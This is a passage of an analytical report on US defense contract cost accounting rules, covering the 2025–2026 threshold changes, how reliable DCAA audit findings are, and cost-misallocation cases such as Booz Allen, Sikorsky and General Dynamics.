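The Trump administration began with the purchasing regulations. An executive order of April 15, 2025, called for a simpler Federal Acquisition Regulation, and the rewrite included Part 30, which covers how contracting officers administer the Standards. A Department of Homeland Security notice described a complete reorganization of that part. The rewrite was meant to remove text that no statute required and put the rest in plain language, but it could not change the Standards themselves.

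Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a speech at the National War College on November 7, 2025. According to Covington, he named accounting standards among the "excessive and burdensome" requirements he wanted to remove. The strategy he released with the speech called for lower barriers to entry and longer contracts with higher volumes, according to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*. Lawyers were unsure what this would mean in practice, and the full title of Venable's *The Department of War's New Acquisition Strategy* (2025) includes the words "It's Really Hard to Tell".

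The strategy's two aims conflict. A longer, larger contract gives a company a reason to invest, but is more likely to exceed the threshold for full coverage. It may also tie the department to one seller for years, which is when defenders think cost rules are most useful.

A month later, Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed on December 18, 2025 (Baker, Brown et al. 2025). Section 1806 raised the threshold for the Standards from about $2.5 million to $35 million and the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million. The Board added the new figures to its regulations in its second rule of September 1, and they took effect on October 1. The thresholds now apply as follows to a negotiated contract with no exemption, held by a company with no other covered work.

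| Size of contract | Before October 1, 2026 | Since October 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Modified coverage | Exempt |
| $40 million | Modified coverage | Modified coverage |
| $60 million | Full coverage | Modified coverage |
| $120 million | Full coverage | Full coverage |

A company with a $60 million contract must still treat similar costs the same way and exclude unallowable ones, but Standard 418 no longer requires it to use homogeneous pools. If it keeps all its overhead in one pool and divides the pool by labor hours, an auditor has to rely on the more general rule in Part 31. Congress has reduced the number of companies that must follow the rules for dividing costs, though the Board has kept the rules themselves almost intact.

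This seems a reasonable way to reduce the burden. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, while the amount at stake grows with the contract, so the rules are least likely to be worth their cost on small contracts. Whether $35 million is the right figure is less clear. The Section 809 Panel had recommended $25 million, and no published estimate of overcharges shows the contract size at which compliance costs as much as the overcharges it prevents.

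Another part of the act, section 1826, exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from the Standards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Broadly, these are companies that have not worked on a fully covered defense contract in the past year. The higher threshold enlarges this group, since a company with a $60 million contract now counts as nontraditional. A company that wins a very large contract while exempt still has not worked on a fully covered one, so it apparently remains exempt for its next contract.

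Section 1806 also bars DCAA officials from sitting on the Board from January 2028 and says other members should have substantial experience with GAAP, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 changes in procurement policies leave defense contractors dealing with government symptoms*. The firm connected this with the effort to replace the Standards with GAAP and seemed to doubt that DCAA would have blocked that effort. One reasonable argument for the change is that an auditor who helps write a rule may prefer one that is easy to enforce over one that is cheap to follow. But the Board will lose the members most likely to know how companies have got around its rules.

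### "Fostering One Strong Industrial Base"

The department then asked companies in an open letter how to simplify audits. It wanted to bring its audit rules closer to GAAP and reduce costs for commercial suppliers, as Edwards (2026) reported on August 10. Feinberg signed the memo *Fostering One Strong Industrial Base* on September 14, according to Inside Government Contracts, and the department published it the next day.

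In it, he argues that companywide accounting rules and duplicate audits have limited competition and raised prices instead of controlling costs. He directs the department to move from the Standards to GAAP at every tier of the supply chain. *Pentagon Memo Seeks to Eliminate Industrial Base Barriers* (Edwards, 2026) describes the memo's three objectives. The first is to keep several companies competing even after production starts. The second is to attach oversight rules to contracts rather than companies, so that no firm has to restructure itself to accept an award. The third is to rely first on the independent audits that companies already undergo, and to reserve the department's own oversight for high-risk work where no alternative exists. An appendix assigns the work to senior officials, with deadlines of 7 to 180 days.

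If the department can keep two capable suppliers bidding against each other, it has less need to know how either one divides its overhead. But it buys many of its most expensive weapons from a single maker, and a second shipyard for nuclear submarines would cost billions of dollars. Feinberg allows for this by keeping the heaviest oversight for what he called "the narrow set of work that genuinely demands them", although that work may not be so narrow when measured by value.

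Attaching the rules to contracts would help the electronics maker, which could accept one radar contract without changing how it accounts for everything else. But a contract's share of overhead depends on the company's other work. In the audit of the plant, the missing 80,000 hours were all for commercial repairs. An auditor who checked only the government contracts' records would have found 1.2 million correctly recorded hours and no sign of the mistake. The department can avoid this problem by agreeing on a fixed price or a fixed overhead rate in advance. If it reimburses actual overhead, someone has to check the whole allocation base, including commercial work.

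Feinberg also presented the policy as an exchange. The department would pay fair prices with honest margins, and companies would share, when asked, the cost information they already keep. That information could be valuable when it comes from a defense contractor with detailed contract records, but a company that keeps only the records it needs for GAAP may have no reliable figure for what a government job cost.

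His August memo, which called for actual costs from suppliers at every tier, is hard to reconcile with this offer. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a research organization that generally favors free markets, wants the department to repeal the memo in full. His *The Pentagon Struggles with the Ghost of Rickover* (2026) urged officials to stop following Rickover's example from the 1960s, when he campaigned for cost rules, and to imitate his innovation in the 1950s, when he built the nuclear navy. Rickover might have objected that he learned to distrust contractors' accounts by buying reactors from them.

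Feinberg cannot repeal the Standards, because only the Board can amend them and only Congress can change the law behind them. He can tell his officials to hold more competitions, buy more commercial products, use waivers where the law allows, and press the Board for further cuts. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, a $200 million cost-reimbursement contract with a single supplier remains under full coverage. Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026) reported that David Berteau, the former defense acquisition official, called the memo a huge step but expected "a long journey between this memo and actually implementing it in contracts".

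By early December, the department was still near the start of that process. GAO found that agencies had made progress on most of the recent legal requirements concerning the Standards. The department had lent experts to the Board and, in March 2026, had sent Congress a list of its completed and planned actions. Two defense agencies had identified the guidance and procedures they would have to rewrite and the training their staff would need. GAO expected the new thresholds to reduce the number of contracts and companies under the Standards, but the thresholds had been in force for only two months.

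## How far the audit findings can be trusted

Whether the Department of Defense can safely audit less depends partly on what its auditors find now. According to DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis*, they examined $788.4 billion in contract costs that year, issued 2,480 audit reports and saved $5.3 billion. The agency's budget was $707.9 million, so each dollar of auditing returned about $7.50. According to DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025), the agency examined $599.8 billion the year before, issued 2,465 reports, saved $5.1 billion and returned $7.20 per dollar.

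Most of the savings in these totals are not overcharges that the government recovered. If they were, the totals would nearly settle the argument for having a government auditor.

### How DCAA counts savings

DCAA calls a cost an *exception* when an auditor reports it as contrary to the law, the regulations or the contract. The agency counts a saving only after the contracting officer has acted on the audit, which can take years. The savings for fiscal 2024 therefore come mostly from earlier audits, and dividing them by the $15.9 billion of exceptions in that year's reports would be a mistake.

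DCAA breaks down the fiscal 2024 results by type of audit.

| Type of audit | Net savings | Cost of the audits | Savings per dollar | Exceptions sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price proposals | $1,991 million | $170 million | $11.70 | 57.9% |
| Business systems, the Standards and certified cost data | $2,004 million | $177 million | $11.30 | 53.2% |
| Incurred costs | $853 million | $241 million | $3.50 | 31.4% |
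| Claims and terminated contracts | $247 million | $121 million | $2.00 | 45.4% |
| All audits | $5,095 million | $709 million | $7.20 | 48.9% |

Auditors review price proposals before the government signs a contract, so the savings in the first row are reductions in what companies asked for. Suppose a company expects a job to cost $100 million but asks for $106 million because it assumes the auditors will object to something. The auditors question $8 million, and the contracting officer gets the estimate down by $5 million. DCAA records a $5 million saving, but the government has agreed to a cost $1 million higher than the company expects. The audit was well worth having if the company would have padded its proposal anyway, but it saved nothing if the company padded only because it expected an audit, and the totals would be the same in either case.

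The savings in the second row are mostly an estimate. For fiscal 2024, DCAA added $1.7 billion for the presumed effect of audits of business systems and of compliance with the Standards. Counting this effect is reasonable, since a faulty timekeeping system can cause overcharges on many contracts at once, but nobody has recovered the money or deducted it from a contract price. Without the estimate, the savings fall to about $0.3 billion and the return to about $1.70 per dollar.

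The estimate also explains why total savings rose so sharply from fiscal 2023, when they were $3.5 billion, according to HKA's *DCAA Releases Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*. Without the estimate, savings fell slightly to about $3.4 billion in 2024, and the agency's overall return was about $4.80 per dollar. The 2025 total is so close to the 2024 total that DCAA probably calculated it the same way.

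The amount examined is an even poorer measure of how much auditing DCAA did. It rose from about $254 billion in fiscal 2023 to nearly $600 billion in 2024, while the number of audit reports rose only from 2,314 to 2,465. $133 billion of the increase was another estimate for the same two kinds of audit. The 2024 total also includes $62.6 billion of incurred costs that DCAA dealt with by memo instead of an audit report.

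Little of the measured savings can be traced to checks on how companies divide their shared costs. The $0.3 billion left in the second row is at most about a tenth of all measured savings, and it includes audits of certified cost data. Auditors also test cost pools and allocation bases in incurred cost audits, and they review overhead rates in price proposals. But DCAA's breakdown has no category for allocation, so it doesn't show how much of the $853 million came from badly divided overhead and how much from entertainment or missing receipts.

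Incurred cost audits come closest to what defenders of the system have in mind, because they examine money that a company has already spent and claimed. In fiscal 2024, auditors took exception to about $7.40 of every $100 in price proposals but only about 30 cents of every $100 in incurred costs.

That low figure leaves out costs that contractors withdrew. Companies deleted $4.2 billion from 1,229 submissions, either because they realized before the audit that a cost was unallowable or because an auditor challenged it and they agreed. DCAA doesn't count these deletions as savings but presents them as a sign that audits deter overcharging. Some would have happened without an audit, since Standard 405 requires companies to remove unallowable costs anyway. But if audits caused even a fifth of the deletions, they saved about as much that way as through all the recorded savings from incurred cost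 audits.

The savings per dollar also exclude the company's cost of finding records and answering auditors' questions. DCAA officials told GAO that they don't track this expense for incurred cost audits. The government reimburses part of it through overhead, so the government's true return is lower than the published figure.

### Findings that contracting officers reject

In fiscal 2024, contracting officers resolved about $3.0 billion of exceptions from incurred cost audits. They sustained $955 million and rejected or conceded in negotiation the other $2.1 billion. This could be taken as evidence that DCAA questions too many costs or that contracting officers give in too easily.

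The rate is consistent with either view. An auditor may question a $50,000 consulting bill because the company can't produce the consultant's report. If the company finds the report a year later, the officer should accept the cost, even though the auditor was right to question it at the time. An officer who wants to close an old contract may also split a disputed sum evenly, whatever its merits. To tell how often auditors were right, someone would have to re-examine the costs in a sample of rejected findings.

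Contracting officers accept more of the auditors' exceptions to price proposals than to costs already incurred, probably because the parties are still bargaining over the price. An officer can use a doubtful objection to get a lower price without proving it correct. A company that has already spent the money has more reason to resist.

The share of audit exceptions that officers sustain can also change quickly. The consultant Reynolds reports in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress* that officers sustained 42.6% of the exceptions in incurred cost audits in fiscal 2025, up from 31.4%. Yet savings per dollar from these audits fell from $3.50 to $1.80, while those from price proposals rose to $16.20. A few large disputes may account for much of a year's change, so a single year's rate is weak evidence of the auditors' quality.

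Still, a sustained finding is fairly good evidence of a real error, because the company has had a chance to contest it and an official outside DCAA has agreed with the auditor. By this test, government audits find real errors worth about $1 billion a year in incurred costs alone. It is much harder to know how many errors the auditors miss.

### Clean reports without enough testing

When an auditor reports no problems, the company has no reason to object and the contracting officer has little reason to look further. The value of a clean report therefore depends on how much testing the auditor did. In two reviews in the late 2000s, GAO found that DCAA's auditors had often done very little testing.

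The first review, GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008), began after DCAA's own auditors complained to a fraud hotline. Investigators interviewed more than 50 people and examined 14 audits at two California offices, along with reviews of price proposals at a third. The working papers did not support the final opinion in any of the 14 audits. Supervisors had dropped findings without adequate evidence, and in some cases companies and defense purchasing officials had influenced the conclusions.

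One of these audits concerned Standard 403, which governs how a head office divides its costs. The auditor had drafted a report citing four deficiencies. A supervisor told another employee to write a clean report in one day, using standard wording and without reading the existing working papers. GAO thought the supervisor was right to drop two of the deficiencies, though she had not documented her reasons. She referred the other two to an office that had no authority to audit the company's head-office costs. DCAA concluded in September 2007 that the company had been violating Standard 403 during the period of the audit.

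A DCAA official agreed in advance with one of the five largest government contractors on which cost estimates the auditors would examine. The auditors reviewed drafts and told the company how to correct them, but the estimates still fell short. After the company objected to the draft findings, the official replaced the supervisor and threatened the senior auditor with personnel action unless he changed the opinion. The final report called the company's estimating system adequate.

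At the third office, two supervisors signed 62 reports on price proposals, which the government used to negotiate contracts worth more than $6.4 billion. They generally did not review the final working papers until after they had issued the reports, and they gave complex proposals to trainees as first assignments. One supervisor said that contracting officers sometimes wanted a report in as few as 20 days, with whatever information the auditor had by then. The officers also asked auditors not to mention that the information was incomplete, so that negotiations could begin.

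These cases make the sustained rates harder to interpret. If a supervisor deletes a finding before the report goes out, the contracting officer never decides on it and it never enters the statistics.

DCAA disputed some of GAO's conclusions. It replied that the cases were a very small part of the three offices' work and that it had no evidence that supervisors had "willfully" removed findings. It also said that one deleted finding, a possible $3.5 million in overbilling, was based on a flawed audit procedure. The reply has some force, because investigators who follow up complaints will find bad audits. They can establish that supervisors suppressed findings and intimidated staff, but not how common this was.

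GAO's second, broader review, *DCAA Audits* (2009), examined 69 audits and related assignments from seven offices across all five of DCAA's regions. It found serious deficiencies in 65 and lesser ones in the other four. Thirty-seven of the 69 were audits of companies' accounting, billing and estimating controls, and 33 of those lacked enough testing to support the auditor's conclusion.

Auditors often tested only two, three or five transactions. A federal audit manual that GAO used for comparison sets a minimum of 45 for this kind of test. In one review of a contractor that billed the government $1.1 billion a year, an auditor chose three bills, worth $88,000 in total, out of 222. The auditor fully tested only one, and DCAA let the company keep sending its bills straight to the payment office. An auditor reviewing another contractor said he had skipped some tests because "the contractor would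 not appreciate it."

In the four incurred cost audits in the sample, the auditors traced the cost pools and bases to the company's books but did too little testing of the costs themselves. This weakness matters especially for allocation, because an auditor who stopped at the books would probably have missed the 80,000 hours left out of the plant's allocation base.

GAO didn't choose this sample at random either. It picked offices that gave mostly clean opinions on contractors' controls, because contracting officers rely on those opinions for years. The share of deficient audits may have been lower elsewhere. But 65 of the 69 audits were deficient, and the seven offices were in different parts of the country, so a few bad supervisors can't explain the result. By the time GAO reported, DCAA had withdrawn 80 audit reports in response to the two reviews.

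GAO did not redo the audits in either review, so nobody knows how much the poor work cost the government. In one case, though, an auditor tested fewer than 20 of a contractor's 5,530 bills and found its procedures reliable. A year later, GAO reported that the company had overbilled the FBI by more than $400,000 during the same period.

### Why the auditors tested so little

DCAA judged its offices mainly by how much they produced and how cheaply. In fiscal 2008 it expected about 3,600 auditors to complete more than 30,000 assignments, and it tracked the cost of each audit hour and the dollars audited per hour. Several managers told GAO that fear of losing the work to private firms made high output and low costs more important to them. One auditor received a lower performance rating for exceeding the budgeted hours and testing too much, even though Army investigators were investigating the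 audited company for fraud.

A clean opinion also meant less work. Until early 2008, a supervisor could be authorized to sign a report that found a company's controls adequate, but a less favorable report needed a more senior manager's signature. A less favorable report also required DCAA to return within six months to check on improvements, and to do more testing in its other audits of the company. An overworked supervisor therefore had reasons to prefer a clean report even if the company applied no pressure.

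DCAA's own quality reviews should have caught this. In fiscal 2007 and 2008, its reviewers examined 40 offices and failed one. GAO found that 19 of the 40 had at least two audits with multiple significant breaches of auditing standards or DCAA policy. The Defense Department's Inspector General had also judged DCAA's quality control adequate for fiscal 2006, despite describing numerous serious deficiencies in the same report. DCAA was independent of the contractors, but it rewarded its staff for finishing audits quickly.

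### What changed, and how the backlog disappeared

DCAA made some corrections quickly. It required senior signatures on all reports about contractors' controls and changed its performance measures. It also replaced some of the deficient audits, and the Department of Defense's *Followup Review on Audit Work Deficiencies and Abusive Work Environment* checked the replacements. In December 2008 DCAA abolished the middle grade, "inadequate in part," which supervisors had sometimes used for systems with severe faults. GAO warned that this could be unfair to companies with minor problems, because DCAA would now give them the same grade as the worst.

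In September 2009, GAO still thought DCAA had not fixed the underlying weaknesses in its mission, performance measures and treatment of staff. It suggested that Congress consider having DCAA report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense or creating a separate audit agency for the whole government. Neither has happened, and DCAA still reports to the department's Comptroller.

The agency now completes far fewer audits with about as many auditors. Its director put the number of audits at about 40,000 a year in 2007, when it had some 3,500 auditors. In fiscal 2024, 3,469 auditors produced 2,465 reports and 7,629 memos. The two counts don't cover exactly the same work, but the drop is large enough to suggest that auditors now spend much more time on each audit. No comparable review has tested whether the extra time has made the findings more reliable.

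Meanwhile, the backlog of incurred cost audits had grown to more than 20,000 by the end of fiscal 2011, some for submissions dating back to 1996. Slower and more careful auditing may have contributed, though GAO also blamed staff shortages and unresolved disputes over contractors' accounting. The backlog fell to 2,860 by fiscal 2017, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non-Federal Auditors* (2025), and DCAA had largely cleared the rest a year later.

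DCAA did this partly by combining several years in one audit but mainly by sampling. It now audits every high-risk submission above $1 billion each year, a threshold it raised from $250 million in January 2020. It selects between 0.5% and 10% of low-risk submissions of up to $99 million, depending on their size. A company that files such a submission every year can expect an audit about once every 10 years at the highest rate and about once every 200 years at the lowest.

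The fact that the backlog disappeared therefore does not mean that auditors examined the old submissions and found them sound. DCAA could use the low-risk submissions it selects for audit to estimate how much error remains in the low-risk submissions it does not audit. Congress would learn more from that estimate than from the savings total.

DCAA now finishes most incurred cost audits on time. At the end of fiscal 2024, only 19 had been pending for more than a year, though they covered $23.4 billion. Most concerned a single contractor, and litigation had delayed them. The agency also reported that it had cut the hours per incurred cost audit by 25% by removing unnecessary steps. That may be a real gain, but the experience of the 2000s is a reason for someone outside the agency to check which steps it removed.

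### Whether private auditors do better

If government auditors worked this badly, critics can reasonably ask whether private firms would do better. Since 2019 the Department of Defense has hired accounting firms for some incurred cost audits, as Congress required. According to GAO, these firms completed 485 of the 2,408 audits finished in fiscal years 2020 to 2023. GAO also published DCAA's estimates of how much the firms' audits and DCAA's own audits cost and saved.

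| Yearly average, fiscal 2020 to 2023 | DCAA's auditors | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Incurred cost audits completed | 481 | 121 |
| Cost per audit | $384,731 | $45,257 |
| Savings per dollar spent | $2.38 | $0.35 |

An audit by a private firm cost less than an eighth as much as one by DCAA, but it saved only about $17,000 on average, compared with roughly $900,000 for a DCAA audit. In every year, the private firms' audits saved less than they cost.

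The comparison is unfair to both groups. DCAA kept the riskiest and most complex audits, including those of the major contractors where it has permanent offices, and gave the firms simpler ones, so even excellent auditors at the firms may have found fewer mistakes and saved less money. DCAA's costs also include screening all the submissions and closing the low-risk ones by memo, which the firms don't have to do. GAO accepted DCAA's estimates as reasonable but warned against comparing the two groups.

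The firms finished every audit within the one-year limit or had a waiver. GAO also examined 57 of their audits, chosen from the largest orders of the five firms with the most work. DCAA's representatives had scored each one against a checklist of at least 91 requirements, and none scored below 96%. These scores are less reassuring than they look, because the checklist covered matters such as arithmetic, grammar and the marking of documents. GAO did not judge for itself whether the firms had enough evidence for their conclusions.

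The DoD Inspector General's office reviewed the working papers of 16 audits by private firms and reported in January 2025 that 11 broke government auditing standards. In eight of the 11, the firm did not have enough evidence for its conclusions. In all 11, the firm failed to record its work in enough detail or to ask the company's managers required questions, such as whether any investigation was under way. In its completed checklists, DCAA had not identified a breach of the standards in any of the 16 audits.

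Some of the faults concerned allocation. One audit firm accepted $1.4 million of equipment rental that a company had charged to two contracts, although the invoices and accounting entries it had seen did not show that those contracts had needed the equipment. Another firm was supposed to test $5 million of computing costs but drew its sample from only the $1.9 million that belonged to the three largest contracts. A third accepted $92 million of wages after checking that supervisors had approved the time sheets. It had not established that the pay rates were reasonable, although direct labor costs had risen 10% in a year.

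DCAA's director rejected the recommendations. She argued that 16 audits could not show a systemic problem, that the reviewers had found fault with only 1.7% of the working papers, and that these audits carried little risk. She conceded that some of the sampling and documentation was poor but said the evidence was sufficient. The percentage is a weak defense, since most papers in an audit file are routine and one missing test can undermine the conclusion. She was also defending her own agency's program. But an audit with poor records can still reach the right answer, and the Inspector General did not show that any particular cost was an overcharge. His figure of $940 million in possibly unallowable costs is the total in the accounts that the firms had tested inadequately, so the real overcharge could be a small part of it or nothing.

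The DoD Inspector General chose audits in which the firm had examined large sums and questioned little. In 13 of the 16, the firm had questioned nothing. This sample probably contains more bad audits than a random one would, so 11 out of 16 is not an estimate of the rate among all 369 audits the firms had completed. But the 16 audits covered 35% of all the costs the firms had examined. Even if the other 353 were perfect, the eight audits without enough evidence would account for about 12% of those costs.

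The smaller share for private firms, 11 of 16 against GAO's 65 of 69, doesn't show that they do better either. GAO examined DCAA's work from the mid-2000s, most of it not incurred cost audits, and the two reviews counted deficiencies differently. Neither review compared the two groups properly. To do that, the department could give both the same submissions, or assign similar ones at random, and then count the errors that each found.

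DCAA has kept its use of private firms well below the 200 audits a year it planned in 2018. It said it did this partly to preserve its regional offices' knowledge of local contractors. Some contractors have also been reluctant to share their data with private auditors. In March 2026, DCAA sent Congress an evaluation that reaffirmed the program, and it will reassess the program every year, according to GAO.

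Even a better comparison would leave Feinberg's policy largely untested, because the firms in both reviews worked for the government and had to apply its cost rules. Auditors of a company's financial statements do not have to apply those rules.

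## Recurring kinds of misallocation and who discovered them

Court decisions and settlements from a few large disputes show in detail how companies treated particular costs, and often how the government found out. DCAA's yearly totals don't break errors down by kind or by who noticed them first. The disputes are not a representative sample, because contracting officers resolve most audit findings without a lawsuit, and the Justice Department has good reason to publicize its largest recoveries.

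Three of the disputes below arose under the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly billing the government for money it does not owe. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, as the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against Newport News Shipbuilding for Alleged Fraud* (2003) explained. Reckless disregard for whether a claim is true counts as "knowingly", so the government need not prove intent to cheat. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf. If the government joins the case, they can receive 15 to 25% of what it recovers, according to the Justice Department's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S* (2003).

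### Other customers' costs in the government's share

In July 2023 the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton agreed to pay $377,453,150 to settle allegations that it had billed the US government for the costs of its work for commercial and foreign customers. In the Justice Department's *Booz Allen Agrees to Pay $377.45 Million to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, a federal prosecutor called this one of the largest procurement fraud settlements in history.

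The government alleged that from about 2011 to 2021 Booz Allen charged indirect costs of its commercial and international business to its government contracts. According to the government, some of these costs had nothing to do with the contracts, and the contracts bore too large a share of others. The government also alleged that the company had not disclosed how it accounted for the costs of supporting the commercial and international business.

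A company can gain the most from misallocating costs when it works mostly for the government. Suppose a firm does 95% of its work for federal agencies and spends $20 million on offices to win foreign clients. If it puts that cost in a companywide pool and allocates the pool in proportion to labor cost, the government pays $19 million for the offices. If the firm puts the cost in a separate pool for foreign work, the government pays none of it. An auditor could not find the problem from invoices alone and would have to ask what the offices were for.

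Sarah Feinberg, a former Booz Allen employee (not the deputy secretary of defense who signed the 2026 memos), brought the case against the company. She said she had raised her concerns with its leaders without success and then resigned, according to Orrick's *Booz Allen FCA Settlement* (2023). Her suit has a 2016 case number, so the alleged overcharging continued for about five years after she filed. She received $69,828,832, or 18.5% of the settlement.

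The Justice Department thanked DCAA for expert help with the case but did not credit an audit with the discovery. DCAA's *Auditors Contribute to $377.45 Million Settlement* (2023) likewise described its five auditors as supporting the case. If Booz Allen had described its method in writing, as the government said it should have, auditors could have challenged the method without waiting for an employee to complain.

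No court decided whether the allegations were true. The company admitted no liability, according to Insurance Journal's *Booz Allen Pays $377.5 Million to Settle US Civil Probe* (2023), and prosecutors had closed a related criminal investigation in 2021 without bringing charges. Compliance Week's *Booz Allen to pay $377.5M in improper billing case* reported that nearly $210 million of the payment was restitution. That is the closest available figure for the government's loss, but the two sides negotiated it, so the actual loss may differ.

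### A disclosed method that the government could not overturn

Sikorsky, the helicopter maker, did disclose how it divided a shared cost. The government challenged the method anyway, and lost.

The dispute concerned how Sikorsky divided the overhead of buying, storing and moving parts among its contracts. The government supplies many parts for its own helicopters, including engines, crash seats and radios, which Sikorsky has to store and move but doesn't pay for. The obvious method, dividing the overhead by the cost of the parts Sikorsky bought for each contract, would therefore make commercial customers bear some of the overhead of handling the government's parts. Sikorsky had tried to correct for this by leaving commercial engines and used helicopters out of the parts costs it counted. In January 1999, five months after telling the government, it switched to dividing the overhead by direct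 labor cost.

The government changed its view of the new method several times over the next decade, as the Court of Federal Claims recounted in *Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation v. United States* (2013).

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | DCAA, in a draft report | The method breaks Standard 418 |
| July 1999 | DCAA, in its final report | No violation found, because the effect that year is too small |
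| October 2004 | DCAA | The method broke the Standard in 2003 |
| September 2005 | Contracting officer | Requiring DCAA's changes would not be worth the cost |
| December 2008 | A later contracting officer | Sikorsky owes $64.5 million, plus $15.3 million in interest |

Estimates of the method's effect also differed. In February 1999 the DCAA auditor estimated in notes that the government would pay about $140 million more through 2003, mostly because of this change. In September 2000 Sikorsky estimated that the government would save $2.34 million over the same period. Sikorsky's figure reflected contracts whose prices were already fixed. Moving overhead onto those contracts counts as a saving for the government because the price doesn't rise with the cost, but it is likely to raise the price of the next contract.

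At trial, the main question was how much of the pool consisted of management and supervision. If the amount was material, Standard 418 required a base that represented the supervised activity, which the government said was the cost of parts. The two sides had the same payroll but disagreed about what counted as management. DCAA's auditor had counted all purchasing work, which came to about 54% of the pool. The court counted only actual managers and supervisors. They made up at most 7% of the staff who stored and moved parts and about 14% of the purchasing staff, and some of them spent part of the day on ordinary work.

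The government's statistical expert found no significant relationship between labor cost and the overhead from 1993 to 2005. Sikorsky's expert found a significant relationship after excluding 1999, an unusual year in which deliveries fell and the company laid off workers. The court thought the analyses were of little value, partly because they rested on so few years of data.

The government lost in 2013 and again on appeal. In *Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit noted that the Standard requires an "appropriate" measure for this kind of pool, whereas an earlier draft had required the best available one. The judges had some doubt that labor cost met even the lower test, but the government's lawyers declined their invitation to argue the point, so the court did not decide it. The ruling is therefore better evidence that the government failed to prove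 its case than that Sikorsky chose a good base.

The government then argued the opposite, that the labor base had always complied with the Standard and that Sikorsky owed money because it later changed methods. The trial court rejected this too, as Inside Government Contracts reported in September 2015.

Written disclosure worked here as its defenders intended, because the auditors knew about the method before it took effect. But the government took ten years to decide it wanted the money back.

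### Time charged to the wrong contract

Labor costs are easier to shift between contracts than overhead, because one wrong entry on a time card can move them. Even when both ships belong to the government, a shipyard can gain by charging hours worked on an over-budget, fixed-price ship to one whose costs the Navy reimburses.

In August 2017 the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls settled allegations that it had knowingly overbilled the government for labor on Navy and Coast Guard ships in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The settlement was worth $9.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $9.2 Million to Settle False Billing Allegations*. The company paid $7.9 million, and money it had already returned made up the rest. The whistleblower was a former employee who had sued under the False Claims Act, according to Bangor Daily News' *Bath Iron Works competitor will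 repay feds $9.2 million* (2017). *Huntington Ingall to Pay $9.2 Million to Settle False Billing Allegations* (Schuler, 2017) reported that the alleged mischarging went back to 2003 and that the whistleblower would receive $1.5 million.

It makes sense that an insider exposed this kind of error. As in the earlier example of the engineer, a time card with the wrong contract number still matches the company's other records. But the employee knows what she worked on, and her colleagues may too. Offering such people a share of any money recovered costs the government little, because it pays them only if it recovers something.

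But the government cannot count on an employee coming forward. Feinberg left her job and then waited about seven years for her reward. Few people would take that risk over a small overcharge, since their reward would be small too. An employee who reports an honest mistake gets no reward, because the law requires that the company knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. So whistleblowers are most useful against large, deliberate overcharging, and routine audits have to find most of the rest.

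### Unallowable costs left in overhead

General Dynamics, which built submarines and other weapons, became notorious in 1985 for the expenses it had put in its overhead. They included country-club memberships and a kennel bill for an executive's dog, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *General Dynamics under Pentagon's gun again*.

*Federal Securities Laws and Defense*, the record of a House hearing that year, shows that a subcommittee had already spent about a year investigating allegations against General Dynamics. The subcommittee had collected documents and tape recordings, interviewed witnesses, and reviewed investigations by the Navy, the Justice Department and the securities regulator.

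Outsiders who can see the records can find this kind of error without an insider's help. A kennel's invoice shows what the money bought, as the decorator's would have in General Meyers's case. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, since it takes no expertise to tell whether boarding a dog is part of building a submarine. Such charges attract far more attention than an allocation base that favors the contractor, though the allocation base can cost the government much more.

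In December 1985, procurement specialists told the Monitor that a newer accusation against General Dynamics, over an antiaircraft gun, was a more clear-cut case of crime, if true. The government dropped the case 18 months later.

### Research that a contract may have required

The gun case depended on the boundary between contract work and independent research and development. A company spreads the cost of independent research over all its contracts, so if it is losing money on one contract, it gains if it can classify some of that work as its own research. The regulation excludes work "required in the performance of a contract" from independent research.

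General Dynamics had a $39 million Army contract to build two prototypes of the gun. The U.S. District Court's *United States v. General Dynamics Corp* (1986) records that in December 1985 a grand jury charged the company and four current or former executives with conspiracy to defraud the government. One of them was James Beggs, who by then ran NASA. According to the indictment, the company expected to overspend by nearly $7 million in 1978 and $6 million in 1979 and hid this from the Defense Department. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Delays General Dynamics Fraud Trial* reported that the company had allegedly charged some of the work to other accounts that the government helped to fund, and recovered about $3.2 million. Physics Today's *Beggs and General Dynamics cleared of fraud* put the alleged overbilling at $7.5 million.

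An unnamed defense official told the Monitor that a regular DCAA audit had uncovered the charges, so the auditors apparently did not need an insider in this case. But proving a crime depended on what the contract had required. General Dynamics said a specialist board should first decide whether its contract allowed it to offset its losses this way, and the trial judge paused the prosecution so the board could decide. An appeals court lifted the pause in 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Cleared for 4 in General Dynamics Case* reported. The Justice Department dropped the criminal charges that June, conceding that it lacked enough evidence.

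Beggs had resigned from NASA after the indictment. William Weld, who headed the department's criminal division, declined to apologize but said that without a conviction "no blemish should attach", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Six weeks after the dismissal, two House subcommittees held a hearing, *Justice Department's Inability to Prosecute Defense Contractors* (House of Representatives, 1988). General Dynamics sued the government in 1989. A senior Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that he knew of no similar suit by a defense contractor.

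#### The Newport News tankers

The same question arose a decade later at Newport News Shipbuilding, the yard that had fought DCAA over its internal audits. In the early 1990s the company decided to build commercial ships again. In October 1994 it agreed to build four oil tankers for a Greek shipping company at $36 million each, although one internal estimate put the cost at about $59 million per ship before savings or subsidies. A year later it agreed to build five more, of a different design, for a second customer.

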